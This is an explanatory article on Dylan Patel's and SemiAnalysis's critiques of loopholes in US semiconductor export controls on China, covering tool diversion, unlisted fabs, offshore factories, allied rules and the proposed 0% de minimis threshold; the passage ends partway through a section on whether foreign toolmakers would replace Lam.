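# Dylan Patel's critique of loopholes in US semiconductor export controls

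## Who Dylan Patel is and how the US controls work

Dylan Patel is a semiconductor analyst and the founder of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, from factory tools to datacenters. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, with the stated aim of holding back Chinese military computing and AI. Patel and his co-authors share that aim but argue that the rules leave gaps. Chinese factories still buy Western tools, component makers and allied suppliers ship goods the rules do not cover, and Chinese firms still obtain AI chips, memory and rented computing power.

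### SemiAnalysis and its figures

Patel started SemiAnalysis alone in 2020, according to his company biography, and is still its chief executive and chief analyst. The firm is best known for its partly paywalled newsletter, which it says has more than 318,000 subscribers. It also sells consulting and data models, including the *Wafer Fab Equipment Model*, an Excel workbook that forecasts sales of chipmaking tools. SemiAnalysis lists investors, toolmakers, chipmakers and policy analysts as buyers of the model, which is not included in a newsletter subscription. The firm markets its institutional research to "enterprises, investors, and governments" and mentions export controls among the subjects.

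Some of these customers gain money from the rules Patel writes about, and others lose it. A toolmaker with Chinese orders, for example, wants different things from an official who drafts restrictions. Abram Brown, who profiled Patel in The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* (2026), calls him a hybrid of media, tech and investing. Patel says Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, once briefly barred him from its events after he published material from a coming conference. In 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised his work from the stage.

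SemiAnalysis takes its figures from several sources. Toolmakers' financial accounts show how much they earn in China, and satellite images show which fabs (chip factories) are next to each other. For the firm's *Datacenter Industry Model*, staff also use property records, building permits and freedom-of-information requests. The firm also relies on private industry sources, whom outsiders cannot question.

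In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) combined a manufacturer's claim, their own assumptions and information they had heard to estimate that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 30,000 advanced wafers a month. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, claims that its latest machine of the relevant type can print 330 layers an hour. They halved this to 165 to be careful and assumed 60 printed layers per wafer. They had heard that SMIC's first fab for 7-nanometer (7nm) chips would have 15 machines. At that rate, the machines would print about 1.78 million layers in a thirty-day month, enough for 29,700 wafers.

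Anyone can redo that sum, which assumes the machines run day and night (the halved speed allows for some stoppages), but outsiders cannot check the count of 15 machines. The authors also reported a rumor of 50,000 wafers a month but said they could not validate it. SemiAnalysis's totals for the tool market generally deserve more trust than its figures for a single Chinese fab, because the firm checks the totals against toolmakers' published results every quarter. Some of its evidence is also public. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) used official trade statistics to argue that smugglers were moving AI chips into China, but kept further detail for paying customers.

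### Four kinds of control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Usually, exporters must get a license before shipping, and for the most sensitive goods BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse. Controls differ in what triggers the license requirement, which can be the item, its use, the buyer, or the American share in a foreign product.

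Country-wide bans apply to specific items, so nobody in China may have a listed chip or machine without a license. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that BIS bans tools country-wide only if they are useful solely for making advanced chips. Many more tools, including those for etching, depositing and measuring layers, work as well on old production lines as on new ones.

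For that larger group BIS relies mainly on the other two triggers. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the goods, so a fab that makes older chips may buy an etching machine that a fab making advanced chips may not. On paper this was the harshest part of the first rules, because it stopped American firms from knowingly supplying almost any goods or services to a fab engaged in restricted production. A seller deceived by its customer, however, may have broken no rule. This matters because BIS depends on sellers to check their own customers, as it has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, according to CSIS.

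The Entity List names organizations, and anyone who wants to sell them controlled goods needs a license, whatever the goods are for. Allied governments with small licensing staffs also find a list of names easier to follow than a rule based on what the goods are for. The list's weakness is that it omits newly founded companies, which Patel says is how Huawei's growing network of fabs kept importing.

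US export rules also cover some goods made abroad. One way they do this is through the *de minimis* threshold, the share of US content above which a foreign-made item is covered, normally 25% for China. If a foreign company sells a tool for $10 million that includes $2 million of American parts and software, the American share is 20%, which falls below the 25% threshold. If the threshold were 0%, the company would need an American license to sell the tool to a restricted Chinese fab.

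The threshold also determines how much American content a manufacturer must remove to avoid the rule. If the same tool contained $3 million of American content, its maker could avoid a 25% rule by replacing $500,000 of American parts with foreign ones. To avoid a 0% rule, it would have to remove all the American content. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, consider that effectively impossible even in the medium term, citing the Windows operating system as one example of what a manufacturer would have to remove. They favor the 0% threshold partly for this reason, but concede that it would anger allies and provoke a severe Chinese response.

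The other route is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which depends on how a product was made. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, from producing Huawei's chips, on the grounds that TSMC's factories relied on American machines. In December 2024 BIS greatly expanded the rule's reach. A foreign chipmaking tool may now fall under US rules if it contains even one chip made with American equipment, and CSIS observes that this could conceivably cover every such tool in the world. The $2 million of American content in the example would then hardly matter, since one controller chip would be enough to bring the tool under US rules.

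BIS made a large exception for exports from 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union, because it expected their governments to apply equivalent controls of their own. A company could therefore still ship the $10 million tool from Japan to China under Japanese rules, but would need an American license to ship it from Malaysia or South Korea.

BIS has used these instruments in three main rounds. In October 2022 it restricted advanced AI chips, as well as tools for Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. In October 2023 it set new performance limits for AI chips, applied them to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, and restricted more types of tool. In December 2024 it banned the sale to China of advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip), widened the Foreign Direct Product Rule as described, added 140 organizations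 to the Entity List, and gave exporters eight new warning signs to look for.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule in a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The new rule requires exporters to get a license for AI chips if they know that a datacenter will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever the datacenter is. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop circumvention through "remote computing arrangements". The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), ranks it as the bureau's biggest move on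 technology controls in Trump's second term.

### From "failing" to "effective"

Patel's overall verdict on the controls has changed, at least in wording. In September 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". In October 2024, Patel and colleagues called them "effective" but said they "need continued updates and stronger enforcement". In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the controls were "effective in constraining and limiting Chinese chip production capabilities".

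Rule changes explain little of the first shift. Only the October 2023 round came between the two articles, and the chief financial officer of Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, told investors that he expected no material effect from it. The 2024 article mostly describes tools still reaching the wrong fabs.

Patel and his co-authors judged the controls by different standards in 2023 and 2024, though. In 2023 they measured them against the government's aim of keeping China from making high-end chips at all. Huawei had just released a phone with a 7nm processor from SMIC, so by that standard the controls had failed. But according to CSIS, SMIC was selling 7nm chips no later than July 2022, three months before the first round of controls. The phone was good evidence against BIS undersecretary Alan Estevez's claim that the controls would shut down advanced production in China, but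 much weaker evidence that they had done nothing to slow it. In 2024 Patel and his co-authors asked how far behind China was, and put SMIC about five years behind TSMC.

They had also changed their minds about SMIC's yield, the share of chips that come out working. In the 2023 article they argued that it was good and dismissed a figure of 10% as nonsense. They cited a few "soft remarks" from sources in China, photographs of cleanly formed transistors, and posts on Chinese forums that suggested little variation between phones, but admitted that none of this was conclusive. A year later they reported rumors of poor yields on SMIC's more complex chips, and in 2025 they said outright that its 7nm yields were poor. Their capacity estimate of 30,000 wafers a month from a first fab has held up better. It is at least compatible with the 45,000 a month that Patel and colleagues gave for all of SMIC's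 production at 7nm and below by the end of 2025.

The 2025 verdict is due more to a change in the law. It rests on a shortage of HBM, whose sale to China BIS had restricted in December 2024. Patel and his co-authors had noted in 2023 that no rule limited the equipment for making this memory. Their view of the controls on tools had softened much less, and the 2025 article still calls the sanctions on SMIC and on CXMT, China's main memory maker, "flimsy". The verdicts "failing" and "effective" are therefore closer than they sound, and all three articles recommend tighter controls.

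By November 2026, Patel, O'Laughlin and colleagues were also arguing against a restriction on Chinese labs renting chips outside China. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill, known as RASA, to give BIS an explicit mandate over remote access to controlled chips (Gibson Dunn, *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors*). In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026), Patel and his colleagues described themselves as "strong believers in some restrictions" and warned that badly designed ones would damage American interests. They argued that when Chinese labs rent chips abroad, American companies take the profit and the US government can monitor the work and cut it off. They preferred something like the AI Diffusion Rule, along with the MATCH Act, a bill that would press the Netherlands and Japan to bring their controls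 on chipmaking tools up to the American level (ChinaTalk, *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*). A week later, the new BIS rule restricted the renting and removed most of the Diffusion Rule.

### What "evading" covers

Patel and his co-authors use the word "evading" loosely, for conduct that the law treats in different ways, some of it legal. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues described an etching chamber that Lam Research, an American toolmaker, could not ship to China from its US factories. Lam could legally sell the same chamber to an advanced Chinese fab from its plant in Malaysia, as long as no American took part. The gap was in the rule itself, and only BIS or Congress could close it.

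Other sales are lawful only because the buyer has made a false declaration. Patel and colleagues alleged in 2023 that SMIC was ordering tools for its 28nm lines, which make older chips, and installing them on its 7nm lines. They thought it possible that people at the toolmakers knew and ignored it, in which case the sellers were breaking the law too. CSIS quotes this passage at length and says the US government "evidently gives these claims some credence", since several of BIS's new warning signs cover this practice. That is some support for the allegation, though officials can act on a suspicion without having proved it.

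Some transactions violate the rules outright, whether or not anyone lies about their purpose. The largest such violation that Patel and his co-authors describe is TSMC's manufacture of more than 2.9 million processor dies that ended up with Huawei. A better-drafted rule would not have helped much, because the existing rules already prohibited this.

Whether a sale is legal can also depend on its date. Lam's Malaysian route fell under US export controls once the December 2024 rules applied, so a shipment that a loophole had allowed in October could be an offense after that.

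## How advanced Chinese fabs kept buying Western tools

China's advanced fabs could buy much of their Western equipment openly. Five companies dominate the market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron (TEL) in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. In October 2025, the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published figures it had obtained from all five. Their revenue from China in fiscal 2024 was $38 billion, which was 39% of their combined revenue and 66% more than in 2022, when the main controls began. Patel and his co-authors describe four gaps in the controls that could let some of this equipment reach the fabs BIS wanted to stop.

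### Tools that serve both 28nm and 7nm

In 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that most non-lithography tools for making 7nm and even 5nm chips could plausibly be used on a 28nm line. BIS's end-use control covers any facility that produces advanced chips, so a company with two buildings has a reason to call them separate facilities.

In October 2024 Patel and colleagues described two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. The Entity List covered one building, while the other could import tools because it declared only older processes. A wafer could cross the bridge for one step and return for the next, so SMIC would not need to move any tools. Patel and his colleagues offer no direct evidence that SMIC does this, but they show that it would be easy. They add that a fab could also have tools delivered to a warehouse and later install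 them anywhere.

The written rules are stricter on sellers than this account suggests. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) explains that a seller needs a license if it knows a tool will make chips in China but does not know whether they will be advanced. A customer's signed statement is not conclusive, and a seller who deliberately avoids finding out breaks the rules. One commenter warned BIS that Chinese fabs might resell whole production lines. BIS replied that such transfers already needed authorization and that toolmakers usually have staff on site.

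In a conversation published as *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider 2024), Patel said toolmakers "definitely understand" how customers use their machines but avoid putting it in writing. He cited service data and constant technical exchanges, but no particular case. A year earlier, Lam's executives had told investors that the company followed strict guidelines and that diversion was probably much rarer than people feared. Neither Patel nor the executives gave a count of diverted tools.

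BIS also approved many sales. The Select Committee on the CCP found that one toolmaker had applied for 196 licenses to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. SMIC's 2020 listing had set a presumption of denial only for tools "uniquely required" for chips at 10nm and below, which excludes machines that also work at 28nm. The committee thought it very likely that the approved exports were not advanced tools, but that is only limited reassurance when the same machine can serve both advanced and older production lines.

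### Unlisted companies and Huawei's fab network

Chinese chipmakers can keep buying Western tools through a new company, just as they can through a second building. Patel and colleagues used satellite images to show Pengjin High-Tech, a gallium nitride startup, building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced logic chips. PXW had been on the Entity List since December 2022, but Pengjin was not listed and could import nearly all the Western equipment needed for 7nm production. They found a similar pair in Shenzhen, where a new fab belonging to Pensun, another unlisted company, stood beside SMIC's fab.

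Being on the same street is weak evidence that these companies share tools, but ownership records better support the wider claim that they form a network. According to the Select Committee on the CCP, one Shenzhen government investment company owns PXW, the memory maker SwaySure, the chipmaker PST and the toolmaker SiCarrier. The committee says Huawei directs nominally independent fabs, including some that make Huawei-designed chips.

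Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, up 27% from the year before and from almost nothing in 2022. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. The network would be the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking tools, and together with SMIC and CXMT it would be second only to TSMC.

The total depends on which companies count as Huawei's, and the source describes its corporate family tree as incomplete. The total is at least plausible, since it equals about a fifth of what the five toolmakers earned in China in fiscal 2024, though the two figures do not cover exactly the same sellers or months.

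Lam's sales show how quickly purchases can move to companies that are not yet on a list. According to the Select Committee on the CCP, companies under US restrictions at the time supplied 29% of Lam's Chinese revenue in fiscal 2023 and 7% in fiscal 2024. The shares for all companies restricted by February 2025 were 39% and 59%. Customers that were not yet restricted, but soon would be, therefore went from about 10% of Lam's Chinese revenue to 52%. The committee says only that Lam "may have" redirected sales, and it alleges nothing illegal. New fabs buy most of their equipment early, so some of this growth would have come even if Lam had not redirected any sales.

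Patel also objected to how BIS chose its targets. Officials had told the *Financial Times* that the controls focused on advanced production, and another person familiar with the debate said some Huawei plants were not yet operating. Patel pointed out to Welch and Schneider that fabs buy their tools before they make chips. Most of TSMC's planned purchases for 2025, for example, were for 2nm chips that would not appear until 2026. If BIS waits until a fab makes its first advanced chip, the fab will already have most of the tools it needs when it is listed.

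### ASML's 1980i scanner

Lithography machines are easier to control than most tools because few companies make them and each model has known limits. ASML's NXT:1980i is a DUV immersion scanner, which prints with deep ultraviolet light through water. TSMC used the original version to raise its 7nm output above 100,000 wafers a month. At such small sizes, the fab has to build up some layers in several passes that must line up almost perfectly. The accuracy of this alignment is called "overlay".

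Dutch rules restricted machines with an overlay below 1.5 nanometers, which left out ASML's 1980i. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) explains that in October 2023 BIS set its own limit at 2.4 nanometers, which included the 1980i, and set the *de minimis* threshold for these machines at 0%. But Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Issues Further Export Controls Targeting China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing* explains that the new threshold applied only to machines destined for advanced chips. SMIC could still receive the 1980i at every fab except SN1 and SN2, where it made 7nm chips. China had more than 100 fabs built or under construction, and ASML told investors that the change affected "a handful of fabs".

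Chinese buyers then switched to the model they could still get. The Select Committee on the CCP reports that Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newer 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. China bought 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, up from 26% in 2022. These figures are good evidence of substitution, but they do not show which fabs used the machines.

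Diverting even a small number of machines to advanced fabs would matter. Patel and colleagues estimated that 15 scanners would be enough for SMIC's first 7nm fab to process about 30,000 wafers a month, and ASML was preparing to ship more than 400 immersion scanners a year.

They had halved ASML's stated speed to allow for a stronger dose of light and older machines. That adjustment didn't cover maintenance, so any downtime would lower the figure. If the scanners ran 80% of the time, output would fall to about 23,800 wafers a month. But they thought only about 40 of the 60 layers were critical. If older machines printed the rest, the same 15 scanners could handle about 44,600 wafers a month without downtime. A month later, Patel and colleagues put SMIC's existing 7nm capacity at nearly 20,000.

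The 2023 article also predicted that, if the restrictions did not change, Huawei and SMIC would have a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026. The authors meant a chip made with a process that fits more than 130 million transistors per square millimeter. They argued that China could afford to make such chips without EUV machines. Lithography makes up about 30% of the cost of a 5nm process, and doing it without EUV would add 55% to 60% to that part, so the whole process would cost only about 20% more before losses from defective chips.

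BIS did tighten the rules, so this is an imperfect test of the forecast, but later descriptions of SMIC's technology are less impressive. Patel and his colleagues called SMIC's next process, N+3, "5nm" in 2023, but by October 2024 they were calling it roughly 6nm. Such labels are loose, but a teardown of a finished chip can check the forecast's density figure. The claim that SMIC faced no limit on capacity has held up less well, since the Select Committee on the CCP found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only a little since 2020.

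### CXMT and the 18nm limit

The rules for memory use a different threshold. In 2022 BIS restricted tools for fabs making DRAM, the main working memory in computers, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeating features on the chip. The restriction seemed to cover CXMT.

Patel has given two accounts of what happened next. In October 2024 he and his colleagues wrote that the 2023 rules changed how half-pitch was calculated, which put CXMT's unchanged process just above the limit. They added that CXMT had renamed the process from 17nm or 18.5nm to 19nm. Five weeks later, Patel told Welch and Schneider that CXMT had simply relabeled its 17nm technology as 18.5nm, and he did not mention the calculation.

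The text of the 2023 rule supports part of the first account. A commenter had told BIS that the 2022 rule never defined half-pitch, and BIS agreed and specified a method. The method was new, but it didn't replace an earlier official formula, which weakens the suggestion that BIS changed a settled definition to suit CXMT. The authors also hint at lobbying by Applied Materials, which they say had earned more than $3 billion from CXMT, but they give no evidence that it influenced the definition. Relabeling would have been most useful before BIS specified a formula, when sellers had little but the name of a process to compare with the limit.

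Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology* notes that BIS changed the definition of an advanced chip again in December 2024. Patel said the new definition used physical measurements, including memory cell size, to prevent such ambiguity. But BIS left CXMT off the Entity List. Patel described CXMT as China's largest single equipment buyer and Applied Materials' biggest Chinese customer.

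Patel also cited a paper on a transistor below the 18nm limit, which CXMT had presented at an American conference. The paper is weak evidence of a violation, since the end-use control applies to facilities that produce advanced chips, and making a research device is not production. CXMT's omission from the list is still hard to explain, particularly as the company was preparing to make HBM. In October 2025 the Select Committee on the CCP still called CXMT the "one major exception" among advanced Chinese chipmakers, which were typically on the list. All five toolmakers also sold to CXMT's sister company CXJD, which was under no US restriction.

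### The "death spiral" dispute

The toolmakers' revenue from China peaked while these gaps were open. China accounted for 48% of Lam's revenue and 46% of ASML's in the third quarter of 2023. China's share of ASML's revenue was 36% for 2024 and 24% in the first quarter of 2025.

Some of this money came from companies that the US government considered dangerous. The Select Committee on the CCP found that SMIC's Beijing company, the flash-memory maker YMTC, and the chipmakers SwaySure, PST and SiEn were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers from 2022 to 2024. The committee calls a company "restricted" if it is on any of three US lists, one of which only limits investment. SwaySure, PST and SiEn joined a list only in December 2024, so a better measure is the committee's count of sales to companies that were already restricted at the time. In 2024 the three American toolmakers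 together sold those companies $786 million of equipment, 56% less than in 2022. TEL sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, mostly free of the licensing rules that bound their American rivals.

In 2024 two California Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, warned the Commerce Department in writing that export controls put some toolmakers at risk of a "death spiral". They feared that lost sales would cut research spending and that foreign competitors would take over the market. Patel and colleagues called this "absurd". They wrote that American toolmakers had kept revenue near record levels in the two years after October 2022, during an industry downturn. They added that gross margins had risen, research budgets had held up, and the largest companies expected 2025 to be their best year yet.

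These results refute the claim that the existing controls were ruining the companies, but they do not show that tighter controls would be harmless. Patel and his co-authors name China as the main reason margins rose, and say that sales exploded once Chinese buyers learned to use the loopholes. Closing those loopholes would therefore take away some of the companies' income.

Lam is a better test, because it lost perhaps its largest customer, a Chinese flash-memory maker, to the 2022 rules and was growing again by 2024. But other Chinese buyers made up for much of the lost sales. China's share of Lam's revenue rose from about a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than two-fifths in fiscal 2024, according to the committee's figures.

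Patel's side also argues that customers elsewhere would buy the tools China could not. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that fabs shut out of China "would be built somewhere else", perhaps after "a temporary hiccup". That is reasonable for chips the world needs anyway. But in the 2023 article, Patel and colleagues described much of the planned Chinese capacity as excess that served national self-sufficiency, and nobody else would have a reason to build those duplicate fabs if China could not.

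Gregory Allen of CSIS told Welch and Schneider that Chinese buyers had stockpiled three to five years' worth of equipment, so their demand would fall with or without new controls. Patel expected the demand to last longer. ASML's drop to 24% fits Allen's view better, though it covers only one quarter at one company. Patel and his co-authors concede that controls cost American companies money, but call the loss short-term and recoverable. The evidence supports their view that the companies would survive more than it supports their view of how large the loss would be.

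### The Applied Materials case

BIS (2026) announced in February that Applied Materials would pay about $252 million for sending ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon, to SMIC without licenses. The penalty was the second-highest BIS had ever imposed and equaled the legal maximum of twice the value of the goods.

BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes how Applied partly built the machines in Massachusetts, finished and tested them at its South Korean subsidiary, and shipped them on to China. Staff had begun planning this "dual-build" process in spring 2020, in case the government restricted SMIC. When BIS told Applied in September 2020 that it needed licenses, a manager wrote that the company had to "go into hyper drive" on Korea. BIS counted 54 completed shipments from March 2021 to June 2022, plus two attempted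 ones. According to Particle News' *Applied Materials to Pay $252.5 Million to Settle US Export-Control Case*, the company said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their inquiries without action.

The case confirms that Applied, a leading toolmaker, worked hard to keep supplying SMIC. It does not confirm that fabs used 28nm tools on 7nm lines, because the offense was shipping to a company on the Entity List at all, and every shipment predated the October 2022 controls. According to the order, Applied also kept supplying SMIC affiliates that were not on the list, but BIS did not charge it for those sales. The penalty came more than three years after the last illegal shipment and equaled about 1% of Applied's fiscal 2022 revenue.

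### Listing faster, or treating every fab alike

In October 2024, Patel and colleagues proposed that BIS update the Entity List every month and check what is next to each listed fab. They also wanted it to treat Chinese fabs as interchangeable, presume that imported tools were for restricted production unless someone proved otherwise, and repeat inspections after installation.

Monthly listing would shorten the time a new company has to buy tools, but BIS would still be reacting to each one. Treating fabs as interchangeable would address both the wafer bridge and the neighbor across the street. It would also restrict fabs that make only older chips, which BIS had set out to avoid in 2022 with what it called a "scalpel approach". Patel and his co-authors accept restricting at least some of those fabs. The Select Committee on the CCP went further a year later and recommended country-wide controls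 on all equipment that can process large (300-millimeter) wafers.

BIS kept its targeted approach. Its December 2024 rules added controls on 24 types of tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), and it newly listed companies including SwaySure, SiEn and PST. Allen told Welch and Schneider that the rules also contained language on physical connections between fabs. He understood it to apply only when a fab could definitely use equipment across both sites, and was unsure how well it would work. Patel thought the rules only partly solved the wafer bridge problem. SMIC's newer fabs were still unlisted because they claimed to make chips at 28nm and above, and he said more than half of Huawei's entities were also missing from the list.

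Allen blamed a law-enforcement mindset, in which BIS presumes a fab is innocent until it has proof otherwise. He preferred the counterintelligence approach, where an official can lose a security clearance on suspicion alone. He also noted that BIS managed only one big update a year, because each one required negotiations with other agencies, companies and allied governments.

In September 2025 BIS adopted its affiliates rule, which automatically extended a listed company's restrictions to any company it owned at least 50% of, without BIS having to name that company. That November, BIS suspended the rule for one year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027, so the rule is not in force. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension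 to the trade truce between the US and China.

Even if it were in force, the rule would miss part of the network Patel describes. It would cover a subsidiary of PXW, but PXW's listing would not extend to a sister company under the same Shenzhen investment group. The rule would cover a neighbor like Pengjin only if a listed company owned at least half of it.

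## Component makers, offshore factories and allied suppliers

Patel and his co-authors describe some gaps that adding more Chinese fabs to the Entity List would not close. US rules also depend on where a company builds a tool, whether it sells the tool whole or in parts, and which government licenses the sale. Until December 2024, an American toolmaker could sometimes legally supply a fab on the list by shipping from a factory in Southeast Asia.

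### Factories in Malaysia and Singapore

Patel and colleagues' main example in October 2024 was Lam's Malaysian factory. From there, Lam could sell China an etch chamber that it could not sell from the United States. The chamber removes material evenly in every direction, and chipmakers need it for the transistors in the newest 2nm chips. Even a fab on the Entity List could buy one, provided no "US person" helped to make, sell, install or service it. An American engineer counts as a US person wherever they work, but a subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia does not.

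The route worked because a foreign-built tool below the 25% *de minimis* threshold escaped the end-use and Entity List controls. Patel and his colleagues wrote that Applied Materials and KLA used their Singapore factories in the same way, as did Ultra Clean, an American supplier to toolmakers. They did not blame the companies, writing that "any rational company" would do the same.

They did not say how many machines were sold this way. Finishing a tool abroad did not always exempt it from US rules, as Applied Materials found with the ion implanters it completed in South Korea.

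The December 2024 expansion of the Foreign Direct Product Rule removed most of the advantage. Allen told Welch and Schneider that the rule also covered foreign companies' offshore plants, such as TEL's in Malaysia. By then, Patel said, the earlier restrictions had "driven massive expansion of non-US production". American companies had benefited for two years from moving work abroad, and closing the gap does not bring those factories back to the United States.

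### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

A Chinese company that cannot buy a finished etching machine can try to build one from Western parts. Patel and colleagues wrote that US rules were strict on AI chips, looser on the tools that make them, and "non-existent" for the components of those tools. They thought this order should be reversed. A Western tool lets one Chinese fab make chips, but Western components could help China build a toolmaking industry, which would make the controls on finished tools matter much less.

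They proposed that controls should get stricter further up the supply chain, with stricter rules for tools than for chips and the strictest for critical components. They conceded that BIS could not control "every nut and bolt" but said that controlling fewer than 100 components from specific suppliers would be enough. The three they named were the projection optics in EUV machines, the precision stages that hold the patterned mask, and the radio-frequency generators that power plasma tools.

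They also argued that upstream controls cost little compared with what they deny China. By their figures, a $2 billion fab for older chips makes more than $15 billion of chips over its life, which go into more than $100 billion of electronics, cars and other goods. The figures help show why a small volume of equipment matters so much, but they compare a single investment with many years of output. The example is also a fab for older chips, an area where the same article says "the ship has effectively sailed".

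The authors' main example of a missing component control is Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's EUV machines. They wrote that the rules banned exports of EUV scanners to China but did not restrict the optics, which "makes no sense". They did not claim that Zeiss had sold optics to China. The European Union's list of dual-use goods covers EUV machines and components specially designed for them, so Zeiss would need a license to export the optics from Germany. Subsystems that suit many kinds of machine are a better example of the gap.

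On December 2, 2024, the day BIS released its new rules, Patel told Welch and Schneider that the expanded Foreign Direct Product Rule apparently covered tools but not subsystems. Ultra Clean and MKS Instruments, another American supplier, could therefore keep selling subsystems in China, except to companies on the Entity List such as NAURA, China's largest toolmaker.

Allen thought the gap was smaller. He said that American companies had been barred from assisting Chinese toolmakers since October 2022, and that BIS had just listed many more of these toolmakers, including major component producers. If he was right, an American supplier could exploit the gap only by selling to a customer that hid its purpose or had a permitted one. Foreign suppliers, such as the Swiss vacuum valve maker VAT, would then matter more, because the American ban on assistance would not apply to their own staff.

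The Trump administration later agreed with Patel's main point. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 said that the United States and its allies controlled major chipmaking systems but left many of their subsystems uncontrolled, and it told the Commerce Department to develop controls on those subsystems. But in 2026 ChinaTalk wrote that BIS had made no substantive update to the controls on chips or chipmaking equipment since December 2024.

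### Dutch and Japanese rules

The Dutch and Japanese governments broadly matched the American country-wide bans on the most advanced tools. According to Patel and colleagues, they did not match the Entity List or the end-use controls, so a fab that Lam could not supply from California might still buy a similar machine from TEL. Fabs also need spare parts, software updates and expert help long after they buy a machine. US rules stopped Americans from servicing restricted equipment, but Dutch and Japanese engineers could still do so.

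Allied rules also came later than American ones. The first American round took effect in October 2022, Japan's controls in July 2023 and the Dutch controls that September. Chinese buyers used earlier delays to stockpile, and Patel told Welch and Schneider that he expected another gap of several months after the December 2024 round.

National controls can also fail to cover goods that a company ships from another country. Allen said other countries may have no equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, and pointed to Japanese companies that had circumvented their own government's limits on selling chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. This helps explain why BIS exempted TEL's shipments from Japan but not those from Malaysia, which Japanese law might not have covered.

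Allen said the controls had to be multilateral, or other countries would fill the gap. Schneider questioned this, arguing that Washington did not legally need allied consent because it could threaten any company using American technology with billions of dollars in fines. In the December rule, BIS combined the two positions by claiming worldwide authority but exempting 33 countries.

### The 0% threshold

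In September 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie listed 20 possible measures against China's chip industry but said they were not advocating them. A year later, Patel and colleagues argued for cutting the *de minimis* threshold to 0%. The United States could then require a license to sell any tool with any American content to a restricted fab, or to service one there. They wrote that this could immediately stop China's advanced chipmakers from expanding, and that existing fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months".

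They gave four objections to their own proposal:

- Allies would take offense, especially the Netherlands, which regards ASML as a national treasure.
- China would respond severely, because the rule would destroy much of its chip production in the short and medium term.
- Foreign toolmakers would try harder to remove American parts, software and staff, even if they could not fully succeed.
- American companies would lose sight of how Chinese fabs use their machines. Advanced tools send operating data to the manufacturer and its local service staff, but Chinese law already limits what can leave the country, so the authors were unsure how much this was worth.

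They still favored the new threshold because, they wrote, if AI is going to transform the world over the next decade, the security risk of leaving the threshold at 25% is "too grave". The argument depends heavily on that condition. Someone who expects slower progress, or who fears Chinese retaliation more, could accept everything they say about chipmaking and still reject the proposal. They may have had doubts too, since they wrote in their closing recommendations only that the new threshold "should be considered" for equipment going to Huawei's fab network.

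They did not show how they estimated six months. Fabs depend on outside servicing, so the direction of the estimate is plausible, but Chinese companies had been stockpiling equipment, and engineers can strip spare machines for parts. The estimate also assumes that allied companies would obey an American rule their own governments opposed.

BIS had already applied a 0% threshold in October 2023 to certain lithography machines bound for advanced fabs. The expanded Foreign Direct Product Rule of December 2024 covered nearly as many tools as a general 0% threshold would have. But Patel proposed the general threshold mainly to stop sales by ASML and TEL, and the rule exempted tools that either company shipped from its home country.

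### Would TEL or a Chinese company replace Lam?

Patel has changed his mind about who would gain from a purely American ban. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (March 2023), Patel and Ahmad warned that foreign companies could "easily provide substitutes". If Washington restricted dry etching tools, TEL would rapidly replace Lam. If it restricted certain deposition tools, ASM International, a Dutch company separate from ASML, could win a large share of the Chinese market. Patel and Ahmad therefore picked a safer target, a type of tool for which two American companies held about 95% of the market.

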